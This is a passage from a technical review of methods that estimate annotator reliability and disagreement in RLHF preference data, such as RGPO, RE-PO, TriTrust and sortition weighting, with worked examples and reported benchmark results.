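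It helps to know which labels came from the same annotator. In the original example with seven and three people, an annotator who labels the same kind of pair twice picks the brief answer both times in 55% of cases. If each of the ten people had a 65% chance of picking the brief answer, the figure would be 43%. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and add a correction to DPO's loss. The correction is approximate because it uses only the next term of a series expansion.

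If every pair has a label from every group, there is a loss that leads to the right policy as data accumulate, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for more than three groups under Bradley-Terry, every such loss must ignore the pairs on which groups disagree. If four groups each choose at even odds, the loss discards seven in eight pairs on average. This restriction applies to methods that train the policy directly on labels. A developer can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging them, but this takes more training and storage.

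### Labels that may not be preferences

Mixture models and reliability models both assume that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, citing sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They distinguish four kinds of response: genuine preferences; constructed preferences, which people form on the spot and which shift with the wording; non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them; and errors caused by the task itself.

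Individual annotators scored similar items inconsistently in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

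Among PRISM's inconsistent cases, 44 involved an identical prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These cases were selected for their inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't apply to labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether a prompt gives people anything to have a preference about.

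In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency rather than cancelling out.

Part of this may come from the rating scale. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 is unlikely to be inconsistent by 15 points, so a filter for consistency may select strict annotators as well as careful ones. Comparing strict and lenient annotators on repeated pairwise choices would help separate strictness from care. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

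They also argue that a richer noise model, such as Bradley-Terry with a parameter for each annotator, would not solve the problem, because a single reliability parameter treats non-attitudes, constructed preferences and genuine disagreements all as noise. Each needs a different response. Labels that reflect non-attitudes should be removed, constructed preferences call for a better question, and genuine disagreements call for a method that represents both sides. They accept that inconsistency can be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and training on it is defensible.

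### Weighting people by whom they represent

A developer can also weight annotators without estimating their reliability. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws panels that match a population's demographics and gives every annotator a selection probability $\pi_i$. In the "hard" version, the developer trains only on the labels of one panel. In the "soft" version, everyone's labels count in proportion to $\pi_i$:

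$$L = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on annotator $i$'s labels. Because it is an average, people who label more don't get more say.

Suppose a pool has 80 younger and 20 older annotators, but the population is evenly split. A panel of 20 needs ten of each, so each younger annotator has a selection probability of 0.125 and each older one 0.5. Each older annotator's view then counts four times as much as a younger one's, even if the older annotator is careless. This weighting also reduces precision, because the pool of 100 becomes only as informative as 64 equally weighted people.

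Sana and colleagues applied this to 1,394 PRISM annotators, with quotas for seven attributes of US adults, including age, religion and education. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and had GPT-5.2 judge the answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had helped write. The model trained with the hard version, which used a panel of 145, beat the model trained on the full unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons. The model trained with the soft version did so in 52.0%.

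Representation is unlikely to explain all of the hard version's lead, because the soft objective equals the average of the hard one over all possible panels. The hard version had 5,737 pairs, a tenth of the full data, but trained for the same number of steps, so it went through its data about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues retrained it for fewer steps, to match the size of the parameter changes, and the models ranked in the same order. But they trained on a single panel, and another panel might do better or worse. The soft version's small gain is easier to interpret because it used all the pairs, though it also gave equal influence to people with many labels and people with few.

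Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for what people value. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

### Is downweighting dissent a statistical or a political choice?

The statistical case for giving unreliable annotators less weight is that every method assigns weights, even if they are equal, and equal weights let random clicks obscure the preferences of both the majority and the minority. When a question has a checkable answer, such as the correct dose of a medicine, giving less weight to people who are usually wrong is not a judgment of their values.

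The political case against giving some annotators less weight is that, on questions of length, tone or offensiveness, an annotator who is "usually wrong" is one who usually disagrees with the majority. Giving that annotator a low weight is therefore a choice about whose wishes the language model will serve. Shirali and colleagues hold that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that whose judgements count as human values is a political question. Voting theory has formal criteria for aggregation rules, but those criteria do not determine who should have a vote.

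Whether a low weight reflects unreliability or disagreement depends largely on the evidence behind it. Repeated questions and comparisons with known answers measure how careful an annotator is. Agreement with the consensus on matters of taste measures how common the annotator's views are, and a developer who uses it as a weight is making a political choice, even if it is the software's default. Weights based on care can also have political effects. If annotators who work in a second language are less consistent, downweighting them also reduces the influence of their community's views. A developer can check for this by comparing each group's total weight before and after the adjustment.

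In the example of ten annotators, estimating reliability from the accuracy pairs alone would give all ten the same weight. Averaging their preferences on length would then give brief answers a lead of 0.8. The developer still has to decide whether the language model should give everyone brief answers or ask users which length they want, because the labels do not determine this.

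## Training a reward model on the fitted preferences

A reward model usually learns from sparser data than ranking methods are designed for. In many preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, labeled by one person.

With such data, a separate posterior for each response is almost useless. Suppose every reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an annotator with $\beta = 1$ prefers A to B. The label moves the expected reward gap from 0 to 0.73, but narrows its standard deviation only from 1.41 to 1.21. Every other pair labelled by an annotator with the same $\beta$ gets the same posterior. The labels also provide no information about the annotator's reliability. Before a label arrives, the gap is equally likely to favour either response, so each label has an average probability of one half whether the annotator is careful, careless or reversed.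 Fifty labels therefore have a probability of $(1/2)^{50}$ at every value of $\beta$, so the posterior for $\beta$ is the same as the prior.

A reward function shared across prompts solves this problem, because the network can learn from other people's labels which response is probably better. Suppose it predicts a reward gap of 2 on each of fifty pairs that only one annotator has labelled, and that annotator picks the favoured response on 44 of them. This result is about 12 million times as probable for an annotator with $\beta = 1$ as for one who clicks at random. However, reliability now means agreement with the shared function. If the network's scores don't separate good jokes from bad ones, an annotator with a good sense of humour will look careless on prompts that ask for jokes.

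Developers can estimate the reliabilities before training the network or during training.

### Soft labels from a posterior

The two-stage route works like this:

1. Fit a reliability model to the labels and draw rewards from its posterior.
2. For each labelled pair, average the preference probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the draws. The result $p$ is a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the annotators' votes.
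3. Train the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-p\,\log\sigma(\hat\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta),$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the network's own reward gap for the pair.

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\hat\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability equals the soft label. Suppose the posterior for a gap has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which gives a soft label of 0.62, and the network currently predicts a gap of 2. An ordinary label for the better response would give a loss of 0.13 and a slope of −0.12, so training would increase the predicted gap further. The soft label gives a loss of 0.89 and a slope of 0.26, so training reduces the predicted gap until it reaches 0.49.

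It is easy to train on the posterior probability that A is better than B at all, but this is the wrong label. Like certainty about a Mallows consensus order, it does not measure the size of the gap. In this example it is 0.994, and a network trained on it would aim for a gap of 5.1. Under the scaling model, $\sigma(\Delta)$ describes an annotator with $\beta = 1$, so the convention that fixes the unit of $\beta$ also affects how hard or soft the labels are.

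A soft label also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A value of 0.62 may come from five labels or five hundred, and the loss is the same in both cases. To keep this information, an analyst can draw, say, ten complete sets of rewards from the posterior and train one network on each. The differences between the networks then reflect uncertainty about both the rewards and the annotators.

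Without shared comparisons or features to link the pairs, the first stage gives soft labels that only repeat the original votes.

### Aggregate first, calibrate afterwards

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, also estimate annotator reliability in a separate first stage. They fit the scaling model for pairs by maximum likelihood, with a positive precision for every annotator, then sort the items by estimated reward and keep only the order. In the second stage, they adjust the scores from any existing predictive model to follow this order, changing them as little as possible in squared error.

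Suppose annotators rank three items C, B, A from worst to best, and the predictive model scores them 1, 4 and 2. The scores for B and A are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 1, 3 and 3. The method takes the order from people and the scale from the model, whereas soft labels take both from people.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on a reading-difficulty dataset with 490 texts and 12,728 comparisons, using model scores they had deliberately made inaccurate. These scores alone had a Kendall's tau of 0.399 with the true order. Adjusting them to a ranking that allowed for differences between annotators raised this to 0.410, while adjusting them to a plain Bradley-Terry ranking lowered it to 0.373. Both adjustments reduced the mean squared error from 29.0 to about 8.1.

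In a second dataset, 300 participants compared 30 images by the number of dots in them, and a computer program counted the dots in damaged copies. Adjusting the program's counts to the human ranking cut the mean squared error from 11.75 to 9.59 and raised Kendall's tau from 0.922 to 0.943. This dataset has 8,700 comparisons of only 30 items, whereas RLHF datasets usually have many items and few comparisons of each.

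Xie and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the rewards have lower variance when the model allows annotators to differ. But their method produces neither a posterior nor soft labels. It also adjusts scores only for items that people have ranked, so a developer would still have to train a network on the adjusted scores to score new responses.

### RGPO: confusion matrices and weighted labels

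*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-stage method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) to language models. RGPO needs annotator identifiers and several votes on the same comparison, and it trains the language model directly with DPO.

RGPO assumes that every comparison $i$ has a true answer: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each annotator $j$ has a 3 × 3 table, a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that they report $k$ when the truth is $t$. An EM algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability of each possible truth,

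$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the overall share of comparisons with truth $t$ and $y_{ij}$ the annotator's vote. It then sets each entry of the tables to the share of votes that fits it, counting every vote in proportion to these probabilities. This design dates from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene for combining observers' judgements.

Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two annotators who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. The correct answer could be A, B, or a tie. If these are equally likely before the votes and each annotator's errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers, the probabilities after the votes are 0.64 for A, 0.32 for B, and 0.04 for a tie. RGPO therefore labels A as the better response, even though most of the annotators chose B.

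The method does not pass the 0.64 on to the language model. It keeps only the most probable answer, drops comparisons where that answer is a tie, and computes a separate weight from the votes. Each annotator's reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries in their table. The method finds the share of total reliability on each side, computes the entropy $H_i$ of those shares in bits, and multiplies the DPO loss by

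$$\tilde s_i = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tanh\frac{1-H_i}{\lambda}\right).$$

With five equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 0.5$, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.98, a four-to-one vote has a weight of 0.75, and a three-to-two vote has a weight of 0.53. Because $H_i$ never exceeds 1, the weight is at least one half for any choice of $\lambda$, so even the most disputed comparison counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

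Giving a hard label less weight shrinks its gradient, but the gradient never reaches zero, so a long enough training run can still produce a large reward gap from a three-to-two vote. With a soft label of 0.6, the gap would settle at 0.41.

The reliability score also has weaknesses. An annotator who clicks at random scores 1/3 instead of 0, and so keeps more than a third of the influence of someone who scores 0.9. An annotator who never reports a tie can score at most 2/3, however well they judge everything else. Huang and colleagues say that the scores account for difficulty and so don't penalise people who label ambiguous comparisons. But the tie category is the only part of the model that represents how close two responses are.

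Huang and colleagues presented RGPO at ICML 2026 and report better alignment than standard baselines. RGPO cannot learn reliability from data with one label per pair, because its first stage uses only the votes, not the text of the responses.

### RE-PO: reliability estimated during training

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate reliability while the language model trains. Their method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, uses Crowd-BT's reversal likelihood but computes the reward gap from the language model's probabilities, as DPO does, instead of from a list of scores. A developer could use the same updates with a separate reward model. These details follow the version published at ICLR in 2026.

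For each batch of labels, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the confidence $w$ that each label is correct. If $\hat\Delta$ is the current gap in favour of the response the annotator chose, and $\eta$ is the annotator's reliability, then

$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(\hat\Delta)}{\eta\,\sigma(\hat\Delta) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta)}.$$

2. Update the language model with the cross-entropy loss, using $w$ as the soft label.
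3. Move the reliability of each annotator in the batch towards the average confidence in their labels, $\eta \leftarrow 0.9\,\eta + 0.1\,\bar w$.

All reliabilities start at 0.9. The table shows the effect of one label at that value. The last two columns give the force with which the label pushes the gap towards the annotator's choice:

| Current gap in favour of the choice | Confidence $w$ | Force, Bradley-Terry | Force, RE-PO |
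|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| -2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| -6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

RE-PO reverses labels only from annotators estimated to be wrong more often than right ($\eta$ below one half), although Cao and colleagues write that a low confidence flips the direction of the update, so that the model learns the opposite of the label. The log-odds of $w$ equal the current gap plus $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, so when $\eta$ is above one half, the soft label is always closer to the annotator's label than the current prediction is. A suspicious label from a trusted annotator has almost no effect on the update.

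An annotator's estimated reliability $\eta$ can change quickly. If the annotator has only one label in a batch and its confidence is 0.02, $\eta$ falls from 0.90 to 0.81. A batch's influence on $\eta$ halves after about seven more batches that include the annotator's labels, so the estimate depends mainly on recent labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the full-data version of the reliability update finds an annotator's true $\eta$ from any starting point, if the model's preference probabilities are exactly right and not all equal to one half. If the language model is overconfident, the update will underestimate the reliability of careful annotators. For example, suppose an annotator never reverses a judgement and the true gap is 1 on every pair, so that they pick the better response 73% of the time. If the model overestimates the gap as 2, its predicted rate is 88%, and the update converges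 to $\eta = 0.80$ instead of 1.

To check RE-PO's reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on copies of the UltraFeedback dataset with increasing amounts of artificial noise. They used GPT-4o's labels to define the true reliability. The estimates were close to the true values, both for a single simulated annotator and for a clean and a noisy one together. This test favours RE-PO, since its likelihood assumes exactly this kind of random noise.

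### What RE-PO gains, and from what

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related losses. The data came from UltraFeedback prompts and have no annotator identifiers, so the method treated all labels as the work of one virtual annotator. It could thus estimate an overall error rate, but not who made the errors. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Label smoothing means training on the same soft label for every pair:

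| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beats the standard loss in all eight comparisons and label smoothing in six. It also beats rDPO and Hölder-DPO, two other noise-resistant versions of DPO. On Mistral and Llama, rDPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%, and Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% and 39.3%.

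The DPO row is the cleanest test of the noise correction, because RE-PO first turns each loss into a probability, and this step leaves only DPO's loss unchanged. IPO, for example, penalises the squared difference between the gap and a fixed target, which discourages the gap from growing past the target. RE-PO's formula turns that loss into a logistic curve without a target. RE-PO's version of IPO is therefore its version of DPO with a different scaling constant, so some of the improvement over IPO may come from the change of loss.

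The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral, also depends on the settings. Starting $\eta$ at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 gives between 30.9% and 31.4%, and changing the speed of the reliability update gives between 30.1% and 33.4%. These results are still 1.6 to 4.9 points above DPO's 28.5%. The main experiments used the settings with the highest length-corrected score on the same benchmark.

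MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, records who gave each label. Its training split has 227 annotators, and Cao and colleagues assigned each a reliability parameter. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral. The gains were nearly the same with a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The estimated reliabilities clustered near 1, but a tail of much lower values remained regardless of the starting value.

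These results come from real annotators, but they do not show that estimating a separate reliability for each annotator causes the improvement. RE-PO improved DPO by 3.3 and 7.0 points on the two models with one virtual annotator, and by 4.4 and 3.0 points with 227 separate parameters. Much of the benefit may come from spotting labels that contradict the model, regardless of who gave them. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with a single shared $\eta$ would show how much the annotator identifiers add.

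Some of these labels do look wrong. One prompt required a topic number between 1 and 14 and nothing else. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then continued with a long series of invented questions and answers, several of them incorrect. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) goes further and lets the probability of a flipped label depend on the individual comparison instead of the annotator.

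### Trust parameters: positive, zero or negative

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriTrust-PBRL, which trains an explicit reward network together with the scaling model $\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)$. The reliability parameter $\alpha_k$ is called "trust", and a negative value reverses an annotator's labels. The method learns rewards for simulated robots from simulated annotators. The data still resemble preference data for language models in that no two annotators label the same pair, so only the shared network connects them.

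Plain gradient descent on this likelihood works poorly, so each update involves some extra steps:

1. Squeeze every trust value into the range from -1 to 1 with the tanh function, and divide by the largest absolute value. The most trusted annotator then always has a trust of 1 or -1, which fixes the scale of the rewards.
2. Update the reward network with the trust values held fixed. Multiply each annotator's loss by a weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust.
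3. Update the trust values with the rewards held fixed, without these weights.

Suppose the normalised trust values are 1, 0.80, 0.12 and -0.86. Because trust appears both inside the likelihood and in the weight, an annotator's influence on the network is roughly proportional to the square of their trust. The third annotator, probably a random clicker, has about 1% of the first annotator's influence instead of 12%. The fourth keeps most of their influence, but in reverse.

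In a test with two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator, training was both successful and stable only with all the steps. Hosseini and colleagues also tried the reversal likelihood on the same network, which then learned more slowly and reached a lower score, about 850 against 950, before falling to around 700 late in training. However, this comparison favours the trust parameters because the simulated annotators followed the scaling model.

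As the section on reliability models explained, the likelihood does not distinguish a correct reward function from its exact opposite. Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign through initialization. They set the network's final layer to zero, so that every reward gap starts at 0, and give every annotator the same initial trust. The first update is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry step in which the majority decides the direction, and later updates reinforce it.

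They tested this on simulated comparisons, 200 times for each mix of four annotators. The table shows how often the rewards pointed the right way:

| Annotators | Gaps start at 0 | Large random gaps at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when there were more reversed annotators. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the random start's poor results to its arbitrary direction. An arbitrary direction alone should give a success rate of about 50%, so something else in the training must favour the wrong direction.

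DPO usually starts from this safe point because the language model and the reference model are identical before training, so every gap is 0. If all reliabilities start at 0.9, RE-PO's first update to DPO therefore treats everyone equally. A reward model with a randomly initialised output layer lacks this protection unless the developer keeps the first gaps small. In the simulations, typical gaps of up to 0.5 were still safe in at least 92% of runs.

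The robot experiments used four annotators, one of whom gave reversed preferences, and compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, the method it extends, which treats all annotators as equally reliable. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. RIME, which tries to detect individual bad labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator chose at random instead of giving reversed preferences.

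A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons and two reliable annotators out of five, replacing one of the three random annotators with a reversed one raised the score from 263 to 533. Similar replacements helped in three of the four mixtures where Hosseini and colleagues could make the comparison. But a simulated reversed annotator is as precise as a reliable one, and people who misread instructions or hold minority views are rarely such exact opposites of everyone else.

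Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine rewards and trust, apart from the sign and the zero point, if annotators label enough of the same pairs. Their experiments do not meet that condition. They present the shared network as a practical substitute for this overlap. How well it works depends on whether what the network learns from one annotator's pairs applies to another's.

### Reward models that predict grades

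Some annotation schemes ask for a grade, such as 1 to 5, or for the strength of a preference. A reward model can predict a probability for every grade instead of a single number. The ordinal version keeps one reward $r$ and adds cut-points $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ between the grades:

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(c_k - r).$$

With cut-points at -2, -0.7, 0.7 and 2, a response with reward 0 gets grades 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.12, 0.21, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.12. A higher reward shifts probability towards higher grades. Training minimises the negative log probability of the observed grade.

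The model can easily include annotator reliability. Multiplying $c_k - r$ by $\beta_s$ lets the model treat a careless annotator's grades as more scattered, and giving annotators their own cut-points allows some to be stricter than others. Strictness and carelessness then have separate parameters, which the harm ratings in PluriHarms needed. Estimating either set of parameters requires many grades per annotator.

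The ordinal formula always spreads the grades around a single centre, so it cannot represent a response that half the annotators grade 1 and the other half grade 5. A network with a free probability for each grade can represent this split, which lets a developer distinguish a controversial response from a mediocre one with the same average grade.

In either version, the predicted spread describes how grades vary between annotators, but not how reliable the prediction itself is. On an unfamiliar kind of response, a network can assign 95% probability to one grade just because its training data contained no counterexamples.

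### Uncertainty about responses nobody has labelled

More labels on the same pair reduce the uncertainty about that pair, but not necessarily about others. If 100 annotators with $\beta = 1$ compare two equally good responses, the standard error of the reward gap falls to about 0.2. For a new response, the accuracy of the predicted reward depends on what the reward function has learned about similar responses.

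Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals that also cover new responses. They take a fixed list of features $\phi$ for each response, for instance from the last hidden layer of a pre-trained language model, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \theta^\top\phi$. The probability of a label follows the scaling model. Reliability does not belong to an identified annotator, however, but depends on information $x$ such as age or gender:

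$$\sigma_\gamma(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma^\top \psi(x).$$

The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and $\psi_0$, which could be 1 for everyone, has no unknown weight. This fixed term sets the scale of the rewards, which the scaling model otherwise does not determine. The algorithm alternates between one gradient step for $\theta$ and one for $\gamma$. Its published listing omits $\psi_0$ from the gradients, so a reimplementation should add it.

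This approach can predict the reliability of someone who has never labelled anything, but it cannot distinguish a careful person from a careless one with the same characteristics. It may also give a whole age group less influence.

Once we know the uncertainty of $\theta$, we can compute an interval for the reward gap between any two responses. Suppose two features have estimated weights of 1.0 and 0.5, with independent standard errors of 0.1 and 0.6. If two responses differ by 1 on the first feature only, the estimated gap is 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.2. If they differ by 2 on the second feature only, the estimated gap is also 1.0, but the interval runs from -1.4 to 3.4. An ordinary reward model gives only the estimate, which is 1.0 in both cases.

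Liu and colleagues use the intervals to decide whether one response is truly better than another. They also use them to choose among candidate responses, picking the one whose interval has the highest lower end instead of the one with the highest estimate. They prove that the expected shortfall of this cautious rule shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, and report that the rule can improve on choosing by the estimate with real language models.

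The cautious rule needs a fixed point of comparison. If a single feature has an estimated weight of 1 with a standard error of 0.6, two responses with feature values of 1 and 2 have lower limits of -0.18 and -0.35, so the rule picks the first. Subtracting 3 from the feature value of every response changes no preference probability, but the limits become -4.35 and -2.18, and the rule picks the second. A developer can avoid this by computing each interval for the difference in reward between a response and one fixed reference response, such as an answer from the model before RLHF.

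The theory behind the intervals makes three strong assumptions: that the reward is linear in the chosen features, that the algorithm starts close to the true values, and that the estimates of $\theta$ and $\gamma$ interact only weakly. If the features miss something that matters, such as whether a citation exists, the interval can be narrow and wrong, and more labels will make it even narrower.

### Sampling annotators and rewards together

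None of these methods samples from the full posterior. RGPO uses EM and keeps only the most probable labels. RE-PO and TriTrust keep a single current value for each reliability, and Liu and colleagues add a large-sample approximation to a single best estimate. Apparently no one has published a language-model reward model trained with full posterior sampling over its annotators, although such work could easily exist under another name.

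Such sampling would take a great deal of computation for a network with billions of weights, but much less with fixed features. The Pólya-Gamma sampler described earlier would draw the weights $\theta$ instead of the separate rewards, and its step for the annotators' reliabilities would stay the same. With 4,000 features, the covariance matrix of the weights takes about 128 megabytes. Each draw would contain a complete reward function and a reliability for every annotator, so the spread of a new response's rewards across draws would include the uncertainty about which annotators were careful.

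The model could also give each labelled response its own term for what the features miss, as in BARC. This term is unknown for a new response, so each draw of the new response's score should include a random value of typical size for the term. The interval would then be wider than one based on $\theta$ alone, and the repeated comparisons in the data help to estimate how much wider.

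## Measuring the gain over Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

Reliability parameters can improve a reward model only if ignoring the differences between annotators would cause errors. That depends mainly on how the developer assigns annotators to comparisons and whether some annotators usually pick the worse response.

### What pooling does to the rewards

Suppose a developer assigns annotators at random and fits plain Bradley-Terry to all the labels together. The fit then depends on the pooled probability that A beats B, which under the scaling model is an average over annotators:

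$$P(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)\big].$$

An annotator's term in the pooled probability rises with the reward gap $\Delta$ if their $\beta$ is positive and stays at one half if it is 0. The pooled probability therefore rises with the gap if no annotator has a negative $\beta$ and some have a positive one. When annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the items by their number of wins. A better item has more expected wins, so Bradley-Terry recovers the correct order with enough labels.

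The scale does not. If half the annotators guess and the other half have $\beta = 1$, Bradley-Terry estimates these gaps:

| True gap | Pooled probability | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

The estimate never exceeds $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, however large the true gap. Small gaps shrink by half and large ones by a factor of more than five, so no single penalty for drifting from the reference model can correct for the shrinkage. Lowering the penalty would work only if every gap shrank by the same factor. Training then puts too little weight on avoiding terrible answers relative to polishing decent ones.

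When annotators compare only some pairs, Bradley-Terry can even rank items in the wrong order. Suppose items A, B, C and D have rewards of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If half of the annotators guess, Bradley-Terry puts A 1.09 above D and B 1.81 above D, so it ranks B above A. This happens because B's lead over D is the sum of two gaps of 2.5, and guessing shrinks each of them less than it shrinks the gap of 6 between A and D.

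Pooling also wastes labels. On close comparisons, an analyst who weights everyone equally needs

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\beta]^2} = 1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } \beta}{\text{mean of } \beta}\right)^2$$

times as many labels as one who knows each annotator's reliability. The ratio is 2 if half the annotators guess and 1.33 if reliabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is only 1.06. A real reliability model saves less than this because it has to estimate the reliabilities from the same labels.

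### When pooling fails

If reliabilities are symmetric around zero, so that every annotator with reliability $\beta$ has a counterpart with $-\beta$, the pooled probability is one half at every gap $\Delta$, because $\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \sigma(-\beta\Delta) = 1$. The order then can't be recovered from pooled data, however much there is. A model with annotator identifiers can still recover the ranking or its reverse from which annotators agree with each other.

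With milder mixtures, the pooled labels can favor the better response in fairly close pairs but the worse one when the difference is obvious. Suppose a third of the annotators have $\beta = 1$ and the rest have $\beta = -0.3$. The better response then wins 53% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 43% at a gap of 6.

Non-random assignment can change the order without any reversed annotators. Suppose medical prompts go to a team in which three quarters of the annotators guess, and chat prompts go to a team in which nobody does. The medical answers differ in accuracy, with a true reward gap of 2, and the chat answers differ in formatting, with a true gap of 1. A reward model trained on the pooled labels estimates these gaps as 0.39 and 1, so it scores an inaccurate, well-formatted answer above an accurate, plain one. More labels from the same teams would not help. Mixing the teams at random would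 fix the order, and a reliability model can also fix it if the teams share enough comparisons.

### Faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues compared their algorithm BoRaEM with earlier methods on two real datasets that have outside answers: people's real ages for FaceAge and standard reading levels for Passage. The table gives Kendall's tau and the percentage of pairs in the right order:

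| Method | FaceAge, tau | FaceAge, pairs | Passage, tau | Passage, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 79.0 | 0.3407 | 68.0 |
| BARP | 0.5769 | 79.1 | 0.3435 | 68.2 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 79.2 | 0.3676 | 69.5 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 79.2 | 0.3779 | 70.0 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 79.2 | 0.3698 | 69.6 |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM orders 0.2 percentage points more pairs correctly than Bradley-Terry. The pooling argument implies a gain of about this size, because the dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed gold questions with large age gaps. Each face also appears in about 55 comparisons, so most of the remaining errors probably involve people who look older or younger than they are, and no weighting of annotators can correct those errors. When Shejole and colleagues weight each pair by its true age difference, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rises from 79.0% to 87.2%,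 so most of its mistakes concern people of similar age.

The gain on Passage is larger, at two percentage points for Crowd-BT. BARP, which models bias but not carelessness, gains almost nothing, which suggests that careless annotators were the main problem. Shejole and colleagues attribute the low scores of all methods partly to the dataset's small size. But each text appears in about 50 comparisons, nearly as many as each face, so a mismatch between annotators' judgements and the official reading levels seems a more likely cause. They report no margins of error for the rankings, and Crowd-BT's lead over BoRaEM is too small to show that reversal works better than scaling.

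### Simulated and injected noise

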